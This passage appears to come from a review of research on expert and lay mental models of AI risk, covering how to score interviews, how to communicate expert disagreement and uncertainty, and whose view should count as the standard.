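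In response to the experts, the researchers changed their answer key, moving two scenarios to a different failure mode to reflect the experts' consensus and listing additional plausible answers for four others. In one of those four, Waso drafts a letter contesting a parking ticket and cites legal precedents that don't exist. The researchers classed this as a lack of openness about what the system can't do, but also accepted hallucination, in which an AI makes something up.

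For those four scenarios, the researchers in effect accepted more than one expert answer. That causes little trouble when the answers are compatible, as they are here, since a chatbot can invent a precedent and its developer can also fail to warn users about this. It is more of a problem when experts disagree about whether AI will have aims of its own, because they can't both be right.

Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as problems in how developers collect and use data. A message could fill this gap in completeness without entering the dispute about dangerous agents. The survey largely avoids that dispute because its scenarios describe ordinary uses of a chatbot and its list of failures comes from past incidents. The survey also has no arrows, so its key cannot show how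 one failure leads to another or what would prevent it.

Other studies use "mental models" more loosely, or compare groups without deciding who is right. *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), by Brauner and colleagues, compares how 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic experts rated 71 scenarios involving AI. The groups' views were close on medical diagnosis and criminal use, and further apart on justice and political decision-making. If experts and the public agree about criminal use, a message about AI can say less about it. But ratings can't show whether two people who find a scenario equally risky expect the same thing to go wrong.

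*Reflection of Its Creators* (Greene, Williams and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts in the United States. Ideas about ethics and humanness, the traits that people think separate humans from other intelligent things, were central for both groups. *Explicating multiple dimensions of public's and technology developers' mental models* (Ho and Goh, 2025) has a narrower subject, how the public and developers in Singapore understand AI in self-driving vehicles. Treating developers as the experts would give a clear standard, but it would leave out people who study accidents or traffic law.

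*RiskLens* (2026) compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones. People drew a diagram of how they would assess the risks of an AI product, used a software tool to explore past incidents, and drew the diagram again. They also rated their plans on 11 qualities, including completeness and rigor, before and after using the tool. This method shows what people changed without requiring researchers to settle the experts' disagreements. But a change isn't necessarily an improvement, and people who have just used a new tool may rate their second plan higher whatever it contains.

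### Telling people that experts disagree

A message based on a divided model has to convey the division in some way. Researchers have found that audiences react differently to a numerical range than to a statement that experts disagree.

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as global warming and immigration, some with a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Those told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was put into words.

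In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice compared experiments on different kinds of uncertainty. Error ranges and probabilities usually had a positive effect on audiences or none, while disagreement among experts tended to have a negative one. This is a problem for communicating AI risk, because much of what there is to report is expert disagreement.

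One reason may be how people explain disagreement. *Expert Disagreement* (Sandman, 2017) describes a 2015 study that asked people about expert disagreements on a wide range of issues. People with less education, or who felt they understood an issue poorly, tended to think the experts were incompetent. Those who felt better informed usually suspected financial or ideological bias. Only the most educated and cognitively able people gave the complexity and randomness of the subject as the main reason.

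A leaflet that only says "experts disagree about AI" could therefore leave many readers thinking that some of the experts are incompetent or corrupt. Explaining what the experts disagree about might do less damage to trust. For example, the leaflet could say that specialists agree AI can help criminals but disagree about whether future systems will pursue aims nobody gave them. None of the experiments described here tested this approach on AI.

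Given these results, readers would probably trust a single range, such as a risk of catastrophe "between 0.1% and 20%", more than separate figures for the two camps. But they might also take the range for one group's margin of error and settle on the middle, about 10%, which is far from the median of either camp. Words such as "unlikely" would be no clearer unless, as Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin note, the numbers appear in the same text.

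### Whose view becomes the standard

Calling a belief a misconception treats the expert diagram as the authority and the person interviewed as mistaken. If the diagram reflects only one camp's view, critics can object that it defines understanding as agreement with that camp and treats anyone who agrees with the other camp as needing correction. The objection has some force because, as Sandman notes, experts in policy controversies who think a proposal has large benefits tend to think its drawbacks are small, and vice versa. Someone who accepts one camp's diagram may therefore be accepting its policy preferences too.

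Research on nuclear power shows how much the choice of questions matters when testing lay knowledge. Johnson, in *Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, describes studies that defined knowledge as correct answers to questions such as which fuel a fission plant uses. About half found that people who knew more supported nuclear power. The others found no difference, or found that opponents knew more. A test can include only questions with undisputed answers and still miss what people disagree about, because someone can know which fuel a plant uses without understanding accidents or waste.

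Defenders of the method can reply that researchers need some standard to tell harmful errors from harmless ones, and that interviews can also correct the expert model, as in the Kenyan poultry study that Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe. Such corrections answer the complaint that experts overlook things, but they don't help when two experts have considered the same factor and disagree about it. For example, an interviewee can't tell them whether AI will develop its own aims.

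Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin call it "ethically imperative" to include opposing points of view when choosing experts on a contested topic that involves values. A balanced panel is necessary, but the results still depend on the scoring rule. They also distinguish advice that applies to everyone, such as an order to evacuate a flood zone, from choices that depend on a person's preferences, such as buying flood insurance. Only the first may justify persuasion. Deciding whether to support a law on AI is closer to the second.

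Researchers can also compare experts' and lay people's answers directly, without a standard for correct answers. For *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, researchers asked memory experts and lay people whether they agreed with a list of statements. The groups differed significantly on eight of them. The largest gap was on repressed memories, where lay people were much more likely to agree (φ = 0.76, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation). A table of both groups' answers also shows where the experts disagree with each other, which an answer key hides.

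*Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) reports a comparison of this kind. Eleven scientists, ten people with some scientific background and ten lay people in New Zealand drew diagrams of where they thought uncertainty comes from. Scientists concentrated on formal models of risk and likelihood, while lay people concentrated on control and safety. Coding the lay diagrams against a scientist's would have classed the concern with control as peripheral. But a communicator can't learn from the comparison which beliefs would lead people to harm themselves, and identifying those beliefs is the main reason for having an expert model.

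Another approach is to test whether people know that the experts disagree. A questionnaire could include the statements "Nearly all AI researchers think the danger is imaginary" and "Nearly all AI researchers expect a catastrophe", which are both false whichever camp is right. The answer key would then depend on surveys, which have low response rates. Sandman also argues that counting experts is informative only if each has judged the evidence independently, and he thinks that even expert opinions are mostly secondhand.

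How much the choice of standard matters also depends on the decision the message is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's recipe needs to know that chatbots make mistakes, and the dispute about AI's aims doesn't affect that. But a person deciding whether to support a law that makes developers prove they can shut their systems down has to weigh the link that experts dispute. A leaflet that corrected this person's belief about "the machine itself" would be campaign material for or against the law.
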